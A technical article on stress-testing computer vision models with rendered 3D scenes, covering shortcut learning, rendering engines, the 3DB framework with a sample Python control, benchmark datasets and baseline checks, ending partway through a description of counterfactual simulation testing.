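# Testing vision models with 3D rendering: controlled changes of pose, lighting, background and occlusion

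## What a rendered stress test is and what it can show

A rendered stress test checks a computer vision model on images that graphics software generates from a description of a three-dimensional scene. The tester picks an object, places a camera and a light, chooses a background, renders the image and records the model's answer. Then the tester changes one item in the description and repeats the process. Researchers run such tests on image classifiers, which assign an image to one of a fixed set of categories; vision-language models, which learn from images together with text and can answer in words; and the policies that control robots. They render images rather than rely on the billions of photographs already online because two photographs almost never differ in just one respect.

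A classifier that has learned coffee mugs from photographs of kitchens, taken from standing height with the mug upright under a ceiling lamp, may label similar new photographs correctly but fail on a mug lying on a garden wall at dusk. The cause could be the angle, the light or the missing kitchen. The photograph can't show which, because all three changed together, and the mug is probably a different one too. Collecting more photographs helps only somewhat, because mugs at odd angles tend to appear in odd places. Borji, Izadi and Itti (2015), in *What can we learn about CNNs from a large scale controlled object*, made a related criticism of large web collections, which contain many different cars but show each from an arbitrary viewpoint.

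If nearly every mug in the training photographs is in a kitchen, a model can score well by recognising kitchens. A cue like this, which predicts the label in the training data but does not define the object, is called a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe classifiers that recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach. They also trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing once location no longer predicted the label. At least three rules fit the training images (shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and a model using any of them would score perfectly on a test set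 with the same layout. Models can also use a cue that isn't the best predictor available. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) found that vision models in practical use can rely on such cues more than their predictive value warrants.

### The scene as a list of settings

With a renderer, the tester can pull these things apart, because the scene is a list and the tester writes the list. A scene factor is any property on it that one can set by number or by choice, such as camera height, light power or background. The usual notation comes from Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*. They write the list as

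φ = {V, T, B, C, L}

where V is the object's geometry (the corner points of the small triangles that make up its surface), T its texture, B the background, C the camera and L the light. The renderer R turns the list into an image R(φ), called a render. The classifier f turns the image into a probability for each category, and the category with the highest probability is the label.

A controlled test starts from a reference scene φ₀, which shows the object in an easy, standard view. For the mug, this means upright, with the handle in view, evenly lit, on a plain background. The test then takes a second list φ₁ that differs from φ₀ in only one entry, and compares the label of R(φ₁) with the label of R(φ₀). Alcorn and colleagues changed only the pose, meaning the object's position and orientation relative to the camera. Six numbers describe the pose, three for shifting the object and three for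 turning it, and applying them to V changes nothing else in the list. They also kept the background blank, in the average colour of ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs on which most classifiers of the period were trained. Earlier studies had shown that classifiers can sometimes name an object from the background after the object has been cut out, so with a street behind the school bus, it would have been unclear how much the label depended on the street.

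Changing one setting in the rendering software can change more than one factor in the scene. Many testers use an HDRI environment as the background. This is a panoramic photograph with a wide brightness range that also lights the scene, so replacing it changes both the background (B) and the lighting (L).

A model may behave differently on renders than on matching photographs, a difference called the sim-to-real gap. Alcorn and colleagues expected a gap, so of the roughly 100 3D models they bought, they kept the 30 that looked best and that the classifier recognised in ordinary views. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) instead checks for the gap after testing, by rebuilding renders that the model failed on as real scenes and seeing whether its descriptions agree.

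### Failure, cause and comparison

A tester may want to know whether the model fails at all, which factor causes the failure, or which of two models depends more on that factor. Each question needs different evidence, and a tester can easily collect evidence for one and report it as an answer to another.

One clear picture that a model mislabels is enough to show that the model fails, however the tester found it. *LychSim* (2026), a simulator for vision research, includes an automated examiner that searches the scene settings for weaknesses, and it found failures on common objects in simple surroundings. Such a search is efficient, but its results can't be used to estimate how often the model fails, because the search targets failures. If the search moved the camera and the lamp at the same time, the results also don't show which one mattered.

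To show what caused a failure, a tester needs two images that differ in only one respect. *PUG* (2023), a family of image sets made with the Unreal game engine, shows the same 3D elephant on a road and in a museum. If a model recognises it on the road but not in the museum, the change of background caused the failure. The paper contrasts this with NICO++, a set of real photographs sorted by object and surroundings, where every picture shows a different animal against a different background, so either could cause a failure. *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (2026) provides controlled pairs in 500 scene families, each with one clean image and ten altered ones. The two images in each pair differ only in what is being tested. The elephant pair would show only that the museum background changes the answer for this elephant seen from this camera. It would take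 more pairs to find out whether the museum's colours, its clutter or its lack of savanna is responsible.

Comparing models requires a common set of scenes and a measure of how strongly each change affects each model. Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026) used *MAPS*, a tool that renders objects from 560 ImageNet categories on demand, to compare two older classifiers, ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet. The two match in accuracy on both ImageNet and the renders, but background saturation and light power affect their scores to markedly different degrees, which accuracy alone would not show. Galella and colleagues state that their tool is for comparing sensitivities and does not measure absolute robustness in use. That seems right, because a flaw in the renders that hurts every model equally would not distort the comparison, although a flaw that hurts one model more than another would.

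### Why a failure does not prove a shortcut

Suppose the model recognizes the mug in a rendered kitchen but not in a rendered garden. It may have been relying on the kitchen, but the mug may also be hard to pick out among the garden's leaves, or the model may never have been trained on images of a mug in that light.

*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) presents a framework for debugging vision models with renders and uses it to test a ResNet-18 on a mug placed in 408 HDRI environments. Accuracy was highest against skies, fields and mountains and lowest in indoor and city scenes, which is the reverse of what we would expect if the model relied on kitchen backgrounds to recognize mugs. The backgrounds where the model did best were less cluttered, and accuracy fell as the number of edges in the background rose, so clutter probably explains the background's effect.

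The same team found a better candidate for a shortcut, the liquid inside the mug. Accuracy dropped in views that showed the interior, and the mugs in ImageNet usually have coffee in them, so the team rendered the mug with varying mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The prediction stayed the same across all the liquids at only 20.7% of viewpoints. Coffee made "coffee mug" the most likely prediction, while more water shifted the predictions towards "bucket" and more milk shifted them towards "cup" or "pill bottle". This is much closer to proof of a shortcut, because coffee usually appears with the label in the training photographs and changing the liquid usually changes the prediction.

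*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) turns those two conditions into a definition for robots that take instructions in words. Let T be the task in the instruction, Z an irrelevant visual cue, U the visual information the task needs and A the action. A shortcut is available when I(T; Z) > 0 in the training data, that is, when the cue carries information about the task. The intended policy chooses A from U and T, while the shortcut policy chooses it from U and Z and largely ignores the instruction. The test then pairs tasks and cues in combinations absent from the training data and counts the episodes in which the robot attempts the task that went with the cue in training. A robot cannot both succeed and follow the cue in the same episode, but it can do neither. If it succeeds in 40% of episodes and follows the cue in 25%, it has failed in the other 35% for some other reason. An overall failure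 rate of 60% would not distinguish these two kinds of failure.

The distinction also matters for repairs. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* (2026) audits a model factor by factor and sorts its faults into two types, each with its own remedy. In a shape-classification task with planted biases, it addressed the fault involving horizontal position with 500 pairs of images and an extra training term that penalises sensitivity to that factor. For the fault involving orientation, it added 2,000 samples in varied orientations.

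### From toys on turntables to rendered scenes

Controlled tests of this kind began with real cameras. In *Learning Methods for Generic Object Recognition with Invariance to Pose and Lighting*, LeCun, Huang and Bottou (2004) photographed 50 toys from 36 directions around the object, at 9 camera elevations and under 6 lightings. They took a stereo pair each time, for a total of 194,400 images. Each toy was a single colour, so surface pattern was not a cue. Huang and LeCun (2005) released a smaller version, SmallNORB, in *THE small NORB DATASET, V1.0*, for experiments on recognising objects from shape. It keeps 18 of the directions and splits the toys in each of five categories evenly between training and testing.

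Borji and colleagues scaled the method up with iLab-20M. A motorised turntable with 8 stops, 11 cameras on an arch, 5 lighting conditions and 3 focus settings gave 1,320 images of each toy on each background. *Improved Deep Learning of Object Category using Pose Information* (2016) describes a final set of 704 objects in 15 categories, with almost 22 million images. The backgrounds were printed satellite pictures chosen to match the toy, with boats on water and cars on roads. The setup controlled the angle and lighting but left the background tied to the label, so a network could still use the water to recognise a boat.

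Synthetic datasets could remove such correlations completely, at first by giving up realism. In dSprites, by Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017), a white square, ellipse or heart appears in 6 sizes, 40 orientations and 32 × 32 positions. Every combination occurs exactly once, 737,280 images in all, so no factor carries any information about another. The dSprites shapes are flat, but the earlier *CLEVR*, by Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016), used three-dimensional scenes. Each scene contains three to ten randomly chosen cubes, spheres and cylinders, rendered in the free graphics program Blender, and comes with generated questions, such as whether two objects have the same size. *CLEVR* was designed to help tell whether a wrong answer came from poor recognition or poor reasoning, which ordinary question-answering datasets do not separate. Johnson and colleagues also warned that accuracy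 on CLEVR is not a goal in itself, since a program with the rules of its scenes built in might do well there and be useless elsewhere.

Later tests gradually became more realistic. In 2018, Alcorn and colleagues used purchased models with detailed textures, but on blank backgrounds. By 2023, *PUG* could show 70 animals on 64 backgrounds in three sizes, four textures and four camera orientations. Rendering all 215,040 combinations took about an hour on 64 graphics processors. Rendering time is now a minor obstacle, as the 5,500 images in the 2026 benchmark with 500 scene families took about ten hours on a single graphics processor.

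### ObjectNet, the photographic alternative

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) argued in *ObjectNet* that simulated images were much easier for the models of the day than real ones, so they sought experimental control with ordinary phones instead of a renderer. They paid crowdworkers to photograph household objects at home. Randomly drawn instructions specified one of 4 rooms, one of 3 viewpoints and one of 50 rotations, and an outline on the phone's screen showed how to hold or place the object. The final set contained 50,000 of the 95,824 images that 5,982 workers took, and covered 313 categories. On the 113 categories shared with ImageNet, classifiers from 2012 to 2018 performed 40–45% worse than on ImageNet.

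ObjectNet's random instructions break the usual link between mugs and kitchens, but they do not produce pairs of images that differ in only one factor. Two mugs photographed in different rooms are generally different mugs, in different homes and lighting, and their rotations seldom match. Crossing 4 rooms, 3 viewpoints and 50 rotations makes 600 conditions, but a category has only about 160 images, so most conditions have none. Workers could match a rotation only to within about 20 degrees. Barbu and colleagues list other remaining correlations: people hold some kinds of object more often than others, some categories come in typical colours, and some are harder to turn. A reviewer, in the comments that NeurIPS (2019) published with the paper, added that nobody had controlled clutter or occlusion, and that odd rotations introduced hands and unnatural positions as new biases.

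The estimates for single factors also call for some caution. Barbu and colleagues report gaps between the best and worst settings of about 15% for background, 20% for rotation and 15% for viewpoint. But they ranked the settings separately within each category before averaging, which produces a gap even if a model's accuracy does not depend on the setting. For background, with about 40 images per room and an accuracy near 30%, chance alone would separate the best room from the worst by roughly ten points or more. This problem affects the estimates of how much each factor contributes to the drop in accuracy, but not the large overall drop itself.

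Geirhos and colleagues praised ObjectNet for making it possible to disentangle background, rotation and viewpoint, while Galella and colleagues class its factors as entangled. Random assignment does weaken the correlations among the factors, and between the factors and the label, when results are averaged over thousands of photographs. The factors remain entangled in any single failure, because there is no second photograph with the same mug, lamp and room and only the camera moved.

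## Choosing a rendering engine and 3D objects

To make that second picture, a tester needs a renderer and a 3D model of a mug, and both choices limit what the test can find. A fast renderer may leave out the reflections that a lighting test depends on, and a collection of 3D models with plenty of furniture but few animals is of little use for testing how well a vision model handles animals.

### How renderers make an image

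Rasterisation draws the object's surface one triangle at a time. The graphics processor works out which pixels a triangle covers, keeps the triangle nearest the camera at each pixel, and colours the pixel with a short formula based on the texture, the angle of the surface and the lights. A single object takes a few milliseconds at most, so this is the fastest way to produce very large numbers of images. But the basic formula treats each point on its own and ignores light reflected from other surfaces, so a white mug on a red tablecloth gets no red tint. Shadows and reflections need extra techniques, most of them approximations.

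Path tracing starts from the physics of light. The light that leaves a point x on a surface in direction ω is

L_out(x, ω) = L_emit(x, ω) + ∫ f(x, ω′, ω) L_in(x, ω′) cos θ′ dω′

The first term is the light the surface emits, which is zero for anything but a lamp. The integral adds up the light arriving from every direction ω′. The material f determines how much of that light continues towards ω, and cos θ′ accounts for the angle at which it arrives. Light arriving from the tablecloth must first have left it, so the same equation applies there, and so on without end. The renderer therefore follows random paths backwards from the camera as they bounce around the scene, and averages the results. This calculation produces red tints, soft shadows and reflections.

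Path tracing is slow. Its random error, visible as grain, shrinks with the square root of the number of paths, so halving it takes four times as long. The example settings that come with 3DB, the debugging framework behind the mug experiments, use only 16 paths per pixel and then smooth the result with a denoiser. A denoiser can also smear fine texture, so a tester should keep it and the number of paths the same throughout a comparison to avoid introducing differences in image quality.

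Leclerc and colleagues needed about 15 seconds to render each image with a complex background. They still produced around 100 images per second by spreading the work over many processor cores, which implies about 1,500 renders running at once. *PUG*, which uses a game engine, took about one second per image on a single graphics processor. The hardware and scenes differ too much for a precise comparison, but the difference in speed is large enough to affect the design of a test.

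A differentiable renderer computes an image and also its derivatives, meaning how much each pixel would change if the camera, the lamp or the surface changed slightly. If s is the model's score for the correct class, I the image and φ the scene settings, the chain rule gives

∂s/∂φ = (∂s/∂I)(∂I/∂φ)

The first factor comes from the model and the second from the renderer. Together they give the direction in which a search program should adjust each setting to lower the score. With an ordinary renderer, estimating the same slopes takes ten images for nine settings, which is tolerable, but a million and one for a texture with a million adjustable values. The search follows the slope to the nearest dip in the score and may miss a much deeper one elsewhere. Outlines also cause trouble, because a pixel on the mug's edge jumps from mug colour to background colour when the mug moves, and a jump has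 no ordinary derivative. Leclerc and colleagues observe that studies of worst-case 3D scenes typically use differentiable rendering. They chose a renderer with higher fidelity but no derivatives because they were mainly interested in average behaviour.

A tester can also start from photographs of a real object, taken from many sides, and have software fit a 3D representation to them. In a neural radiance field (NeRF), a neural network gives the colour and density at any point in space, seen from any direction. Gaussian splatting uses a large number of semi-transparent blobs instead, each with its own position, shape, colour and opacity. Both methods compute a pixel's colour C by blending from front to back:

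C = Σᵢ cᵢ αᵢ Πⱼ (1 − αⱼ), with the product over all j < i

Here cᵢ is the colour of the i-th sample or blob along the line of sight, αᵢ is its opacity, and the product is the share of its light that passes through everything in front of it. A NeRF is slow because it evaluates its network at many points for every pixel. Gaussian splatting projects its blobs onto the image much as a rasteriser projects triangles, and can run in real time. Renders from viewpoints close to those of the original photographs can be hard to tell from real ones.

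They offer much less control, though. The photographs record the object under one room's lighting, and the basic versions of both methods store that lighting as part of the object's colour, so the tester can move the camera but can't change the lighting. In *ViewFool* (2022), Dong and colleagues searched for misleading viewpoints on 100 objects from ImageNet categories, rendered with NeRFs. Galella and colleagues list the camera as the only factor *ViewFool* controls. Leclerc and colleagues had the same problem when they scanned household objects. The scans stored reflections as surface colour and did not capture how metallic a surface was, so the team had to adjust the materials by hand.

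### The engines in 2026

The open-source program Blender includes a path tracer called Cycles and a real-time renderer called EEVEE (Digital Production, *Blender 5.2 LTS lands with node physics*, 2026). Blender (2026) released version 5.2 on 14 July 2026 and will support it until July 2028. The news site CGPress has also announced version 5.3, but 5.2, the long-term support version, is the safer choice for a test that others should be able to repeat. Users can set almost everything in Blender from Python, and both 3DB and *MAPS* rely on this.

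Epic Games' Unreal Engine is built for real-time use. It approximates bounced light with a system called Lumen, which has modes of differing quality. According to Epic Games' *Unreal Engine 5.8 is now available*, the new Lumen Lite mode runs twice as fast as the high-quality mode. Switching modes partway through a test therefore also changes the lighting. Version 5.8 can also isolate lights and render a shot with different values for their intensity or colour, which is close to what a lighting test needs. Thacker (2026), in *Unreal Engine 5.8 is here*, dates the release to 17 June 2026. It is the last major version of Unreal Engine 5 that Epic plans, although bug fixes will continue. Epic is targeting the end of 2027 for early access to version 6 (*State of Unreal 2026*, 2026).

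The *PUG* team used Unreal for testing by placing bought and downloaded objects in a scene and compiling it into a program that runs on ordinary graphics servers. A Python library sends the program a list of settings and a command to freeze the scene, then receives an image. The team preferred this approach to an existing research platform partly because it gave them direct access to the 3D content on Epic's marketplace.

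ThreeDWorld runs on the Unity game engine and simulates physics and sound as well as images. It can light scenes with HDRI environments and supplies data on occlusion, which helps in tests where one object hides another. It is now in long-term support and will receive only minor updates and bug fixes. *PUG* criticised ThreeDWorld's simulator in 2023 for being closed source. The current guide has a page on the C# source code, so this may have changed, and anyone who needs to modify the simulator should check the current terms.

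Mitsuba 3 is a research renderer that does path tracing with derivatives. It can differentiate with respect to inputs including camera pose and geometry, according to the project description republished by Ecosyste.ms. It is very actively developed, and version 3.9.1 came out on 7 August 2026. Mitsuba's *Release notes* (2026) describe a feature added in 2025 that is useful for controlled tests. After the first image, the renderer can reuse its compiled code when only the viewpoint or a material setting changes. The same release added support for rendering Gaussian-splatting scenes. The method described in the notes treats the Gaussian blobs as emitting their own light, so a lamp would not change their colour.

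Mitsuba is updated frequently, and the same scene file may give a different image after an upgrade. Version 3.7.1 changed the default treatment of simulated bumps on surfaces, and 3.9.1 changed how certain materials look on meshes without texture coordinates. Since 3.9.0, ordinary 8-bit textures, such as those from JPEG files, provide derivatives only if the user asks for another format. Before 3.7.0, several of Mitsuba's methods left out derivative terms for moving geometry that some applications may have needed, so I would be wary of a pose search from before that release. The test record should include the renderer's version as well as the camera angle.

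ModernGL has the fewest built-in features of these tools. It is a Python wrapper for OpenGL, the long-established standard for rasterisation, and the user writes the lighting formula. It suits tests that need speed but few other features. Dombi (2026) released the current version, *moderngl 5.13.0*, on 7 October 2026 under the permissive MIT licence.

### A 3DB test from start to finish

3DB handles most of the work around the renderer. The user first fills one folder with objects and another with environments. Each object is a Blender file containing a single model, such as the mug, and each environment is a background to render it on.

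The user then writes a settings file built around a list of controls, 3DB's name for the scene factors that the test may change. In the example files, a single number fixes a setting and a pair of numbers gives a range. For example, a zoom factor of [0.7, 1.3] lets the camera move closer or further away, while a focal length of 50 stays fixed. For a one-factor-at-a-time test, the user gives one scene factor a range and uses single numbers to hold the others at their reference values.

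3DB uses a search policy to choose which scenes to render within those ranges. Random search samples a set number of scenes, grid search tries regularly spaced values, and users can also write their own policy. The same file specifies the model to test (a ResNet-18 in the example), the image size it expects, and a table that matches each 3D object to its ImageNet category. For other tasks, such as marking an object's outline, the user supplies a different scoring module, as 3DB's *Using a Custom Evaluator (for custom tasks)* describes.

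When the run begins, a master program turns the controls and the policy into a queue of scenes. Worker programs, on one machine or many, each take a scene, render it, run the model on the image and send back the result. The master logs the settings, the prediction and whether it was correct. A browser dashboard displays the images and can plot accuracy against any two controls. A few lines of Python can compute accuracy for each background.

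The starter example's scores are noisy because it draws 20 random scenes for each object and background, with a new orientation each time. If the true accuracy is 50%, each background's score has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so two equally easy backgrounds will often differ by 15 points or more. Using the same list of orientations on every background removes much of this noise and produces matched pairs.

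### Adding a control

3DB comes with more than ten types of control, but a tester will sooner or later want one that it lacks. Leclerc and colleagues wrote their own for the liquids in the mug, and one of them got from the idea to the finished result in less than a day. 3DB's *Adding Custom Controls* explains the procedure. A control for the power of a lamp could look like this:

```python
import bpy
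from threedb.controls.base_control import PreProcessControl

class LampPower(PreProcessControl):
    def __init__(self, root_folder):
        super().__init__(root_folder,
                         continuous_dims={"watts": (50.0, 1000.0)})

    def apply(self, context, control_args):
        bpy.data.lights["Lamp"].energy = control_args["watts"]

Control = LampPower
```

The first function declares the setting and its range so the search policy can choose values. The second applies the chosen value to the scene just before rendering, provided the environment file contains a lamp called "Lamp". 3DB uses the last line to identify the control that the file provides. To find the command for another property, the user can change that property by hand in Blender and copy the line of code that appears in the Scripting tab.

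Some controls also need an "unapply" function, which restores the scene after the render. If a control shifts the mug by ten centimetres and nothing moves it back, the second shift will start from where the first one ended, and the positions in the log will be wrong. The lamp control does not need this function, because each new value replaces the old one.

Another type of control alters the image after rendering. 3DB's example applies any of 19 kinds of corruption, including blur, noise and fog, at five strengths. Such controls are easy to write, but they work only with pixels, so the fog they add can't obscure a distant wall more than a nearby mug.

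The guide's screenshots show Blender 2.92, which is several major versions old. The installer sets up Blender along with 3DB, and keeping that version is probably easier than adapting the code to a current one.

### Ready-made collections

Collecting suitable objects takes longer than writing the controls, so many testers will prefer an existing set. The table compares three such sets. The entries for 3DIEBench, which Garrido, Najman and LeCun introduced in 2023, are based on the comparison by Galella and colleagues.

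| | PUG: ImageNet | MAPS | 3DIEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 151 (724 objects) | 560 (2,618 objects) | 55 |
| Uses ImageNet categories | yes | yes | no |
| Factors | background, size, texture, camera and object orientation, light intensity | background hue and saturation; camera azimuth, elevation, distance and roll; light azimuth, elevation and power | camera, light, background, pose |
| What the user gets | 88,328 finished images | images on demand, from continuous ranges | finished images and rendering code |
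| Open rendering software | no | yes | yes |
| Missing | occluders, light direction, changes of two factors together | occluders, texture, ground, surrounding objects | occluders, texture |

PUG: ImageNet has the most varied scenes, with 64 backgrounds and nine textures, but it changes only one factor at a time. That keeps the set to 122 images per object, about one for each of the 123 factor values. Covering every combination would require about 9.1 million images per object and 6.6 billion in all, which would take 64 graphics processors more than three years at the team's rendering speed. A user who wants a dark scene and an odd angle in the same image has to build a new scene in Unreal under Epic's licence terms.

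The same family includes PUG: SPAR for vision-language models, with 43,560 images that get harder in steps. The model has to name the background, then one animal, then its position, then two animals and their positions, and finally animals with unusual textures. If a model gets an elephant's position wrong, the easier images help show whether it recognised the elephant.

*MAPS* allows any value within its ranges and any combination of its nine factors. Its scenes are much barer, with one object at the centre, one directional lamp and a plain coloured background. A tester can therefore use it to study the effect of background colour, but not of a setting such as a kitchen. Galella and colleagues scaled every object to the same maximum extent, so a thimble and a lighthouse appear equally large at the same camera distance. That makes the distances comparable, but long, thin objects cover few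 pixels, and a few trains and a chain went unrecognised until the camera came closer than the normal range allows. They also aligned the objects within each class, so the same azimuth should show the same side of any two chairs, but not necessarily of a chair and a piano. The team promises to release the data and code when the paper is published, so a tester would need to check that they are available before planning a test around them.

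3DIEBench's classes do not match ImageNet's, so a standard classifier can't be scored on the dataset directly. It is more useful for studying how a model's internal representation changes as an object turns.

### How the supply of 3D models biases a test

Galella and colleagues searched Sketchfab, a large online library of 3D models, for up to eight realistic candidates for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. They kept models with licences that allow free redistribution, and removed AI-generated ones and those whose creators had opted out of AI use. This left no suitable models for 440 categories.

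*MAPS* covers more than 80% of ImageNet's musical instruments, furniture and vehicles, but only about 13% of its mammals. Dogs account for much of this gap, since ImageNet has 118 breeds and *MAPS* has five. WordNet, the dictionary from which ImageNet takes its categories, arranges words from general to specific. The odds that *MAPS* includes a category fall by about 24% with each step towards the specific, or about 21% with dogs excluded.

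Average accuracy on such a set mostly reflects manufactured objects. If poor light makes fur harder to recognise than varnished wood, the test will understate the effect of light on a model used for wildlife photographs. Comparing accuracy on *MAPS* with accuracy on all of ImageNet has a similar flaw, because ImageNet includes over a hundred easily confused dog breeds and *MAPS* includes almost none. The comparison should use only the categories that both sets contain.

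The few animals in the set also have a fixed posture, because *MAPS* removed the internal skeletons that animators use to pose a figure during clean-up. The polar bear stands the same way in every picture, so turning it in front of the camera does not test how a vision model handles a bear that is lying down or swimming.

Having few objects per category is also a problem, because a single object can greatly affect the results. Half the categories in *MAPS* have four objects or fewer. In Leclerc and colleagues' tests on a plain white background and in an easy pose, the classifier recognised the rendered lemon 100% of the time, against 76% for photographs of lemons. It recognised the rendered bowl 17.5% of the time, against 84% for photographs, and the rendered mug 13.4% of the time, against 42%. The likely reason is that this lemon was easy to recognise and this bowl was unusual, since rendering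 itself seems unlikely to help with lemons and hurt with bowls. The mug's low score also limits what the earlier mug experiments can show about mugs in general, because the model had trouble with that mug even before the background changed.

The best remedy is to use more objects per category. If more aren't available, a tester can report results for each object, average animals and manufactured goods separately, and treat an effect that appears with only one 3D mug as a finding about that mug.

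### An engine for three questions

Suppose a tester wants to know at which orientations a classifier stops recognising household objects. Steps of 10 degrees in three angles give 36 × 18 × 36 = 23,328 views per object, or about 2.3 million for 100 objects. Rendering them would take over a year on one processor core at 15 seconds each, or 27 days on a graphics processor at one second each. ModernGL can plausibly draw 300 simple images per second, so it would take a little over two hours. Its plain lighting matters little here because the light and the blank background stay the same throughout. The tester can render a sample of the failures again in Cycles to check whether they persist.

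A test of whether a vision-language model still recognises a steel kettle when the lamp moves behind it should use Blender and Cycles from the start. Nearly everything visible on polished steel is a reflection, and reflections are what simple rasterisation handles worst. The test is also small, since two thousand images at 15 seconds each take one processor core about eight hours. The tester should move a separate lamp and keep the HDRI environment fixed.

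Mitsuba 3 is the best choice for finding the smallest change to the pattern on a mug that makes a classifier mislabel the mug. The pattern may have a million adjustable values, too many to try one by one, but Mitsuba 3 computes derivatives that can be used to adjust them all at once. Blender is enough for testing only the mug's angle and the lamp's position. *MAPS* has only nine settings to adjust, so it doesn't need derivatives. To find a recognisable view of each object, its search program renders six scenes at a time and moves towards those with the highest scores.

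## Setting a baseline and a fair measure

The search for a recognisable view is a baseline check. Every controlled test needs one, to confirm that the model recognises the render in an easy scene before the tester changes anything. If a classifier labels an upright, evenly lit mug "bucket" both before and after the tester moves the lamp, moving the lamp did not cause the second error.

The baseline also limits how large an effect the test can measure. Leclerc and colleagues' rendered mug, for instance, had a baseline accuracy of only 13.4%. Changing the scene can lower that by at most 13.4 points but raise it by up to 86.6, so experiments with this mug mostly show what makes it easier to recognise.

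### Three baseline checks

Alcorn and colleagues rendered each of their 30 objects in 36 common views, turning it in steps of 30 degrees at three camera distances. Inception-v3, the classifier under test, labelled 83.23% of these renders correctly, against 77.45% of ImageNet photographs. The higher score doesn't mean the renders were easier than photographs, because the photographs span 1,000 categories, including many dog breeds, while the renders cover 30, mostly vehicles. The team had also kept only objects that Inception-v3 recognised with high confidence, so a high score was expected.

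They also matched 56 photographs with renders of the same kind of object in the same pose, and the classifier's first choice was the same for both images in 71.43% of the pairs. This is a more demanding check than comparing accuracy, because the model has to make the same mistakes on both images. But the 17 objects in those pairs were not among the 30 in the main experiments.

Leclerc and colleagues compared each of their 16 objects with photographs of the same category, which is fairer. This exposed low scores for the bowl (17.5%) and the mug. An average would have hidden them, because the banana, baseball, bowl, drill, golf ball, hammer, lemon and mug together average 69%, close to the classifier's 69.8% on ImageNet as a whole. The team kept the bowl and the mug, but in their texture experiment they scored only the renders that the model had classified correctly with the original texture,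 so they could not mistake a low baseline for an effect of texture.

Galella and colleagues use a much less demanding baseline. For each 3D model, they search the ranges of their nine factors for any scene that a reference classifier labels correctly. They use an evolutionary search method called CMA-ES, which tries six scenes per round. After each round, it shifts and reshapes the region it samples from, towards the scenes in which the classifier assigns the most probability to the correct category. The search stops at the first correct label, and an object counts as a failure if ten attempts of 100 rounds each, or 6,000 images in total, produce none.

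AlexNet, the oldest of the three reference classifiers, recognised 98.6% of the 2,618 objects in at least one scene, and ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 each recognised 99.5%. The median search for ViT-B/16 took seven rounds, or about 42 images.

A single correct image is weak evidence that an object is well made. When Alcorn and colleagues put their 30 objects in random poses, the wrong answers included 990 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels, and the median object drew 240 different wrong labels with a confidence of at least 0.7. If random poses can produce so many wrong labels, a search through thousands of scenes will sometimes find the right label for a badly made object too. Galella and colleagues also inspected every object by eye, which partly addresses this risk but doesn't supply a reference scene. The scene that the model labelled correctly may show a chair from below against a purple background,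 and the tester would have to check separately whether the model recognises the chair in an ordinary view.

### When a model picks the objects

The objects that pass a stricter check are no longer typical of those the tester started with. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) dropped any object with fewer than 10% of its renders classified correctly, and any object without a clear most common label. The resulting test set had 14,789 objects from a collection of 46,207. Results on such a set describe objects that a classifier can already recognize in at least some views. The filter has probably removed unusual bowls, for example, which a household robot may well encounter.

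The model used to select test images also affects how other models score on them. ImageNet-A's makers chose its photographs because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, found that classifiers less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while scores rose steeply among more accurate classifiers. The trend changed at ResNet-50's level of accuracy because that model had determined which photographs were in the set.

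Keeping only the objects that one model recognises creates the opposite bias. That model starts at 100%, other models start lower, and any object that only another model recognises is left out of the test. The three reference classifiers in *MAPS* are also among the 20 models it compares, but so few objects failed the check that this can hardly have affected the comparison.

Even with only one model, keeping only the objects it recognises at baseline can produce a drop in accuracy that no scene factor caused. Suppose a model recognises each object in 80% of easy views, depending on incidental details of the view. The tester renders one easy view of each object and keeps the objects the model got right, so the baseline is 100%. On a second easy view of the same objects, the model will score about 80%. If the tester moved the lamp between the two views, the lamp will seem to have caused the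 20-point drop.

The tester can avoid this by using one set of renders to choose the objects and another to measure the baseline. Either people or a model outside the comparison should choose the objects when the test compares models.

### Counterfactual Simulation Testing

In *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing*, Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues (2022) applied the baseline check to each model separately, scene by scene. To learn which design copes better with changes in a scene, they compared ConvNeXt, which scans an image with small filters, with Swin, a transformer, which relates patches of the image to one another. They paired models of similar size and accuracy. For example, the Small versions score 83.1% (ConvNeXt) and 83.2% (Swin) on ImageNet.

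On the team's renders, however, the same two models score 27.7% and 22.1%. If ConvNeXt also did better on objects seen from above, for example, plain accuracy wouldn't show whether it handles that angle better or just handles renders better.

The team's dataset, NVD (Naturalistic Variation Object Dataset), has 272,000 images of 92 objects from 17 ImageNet categories. The team used ThreeDWorld to place each object on a table in a virtual kitchen, under 27 HDRI environments. In separate parts of the dataset they

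- turned the object in steps of 15 degrees,
- moved the camera around it in steps of 30 degrees,
- raised the camera from table level to directly overhead in steps of 5 degrees,
- shrank the object to as little as a fifth of its size, and
- slid one of three occluders across the view.

The rest of the kitchen stayed the same. The team had left out iPods and paintbrushes because all the models did very badly on them, and dropped seven more objects for poor quality or inconsistent size.

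Each part has its own reference scene. For the raised camera it is the view from 45 degrees, for the shrinking object it is full size, and for the occluders it is the scene without one. Let R(θ) be the set of scenes that a model gets right when the factor has the value θ, and let θ₀ be the reference value. The conserved-prediction rate is

C(θ) = |R(θ₀) ∩ R(θ)| / |R(θ₀)|

where the vertical bars count scenes. The denominator is the number of scenes that the model gets right in the reference version, and the numerator is how many of those it still gets right after the change. Ruiz and colleagues call this the proportion of correct conserved predictions, or PCCP.

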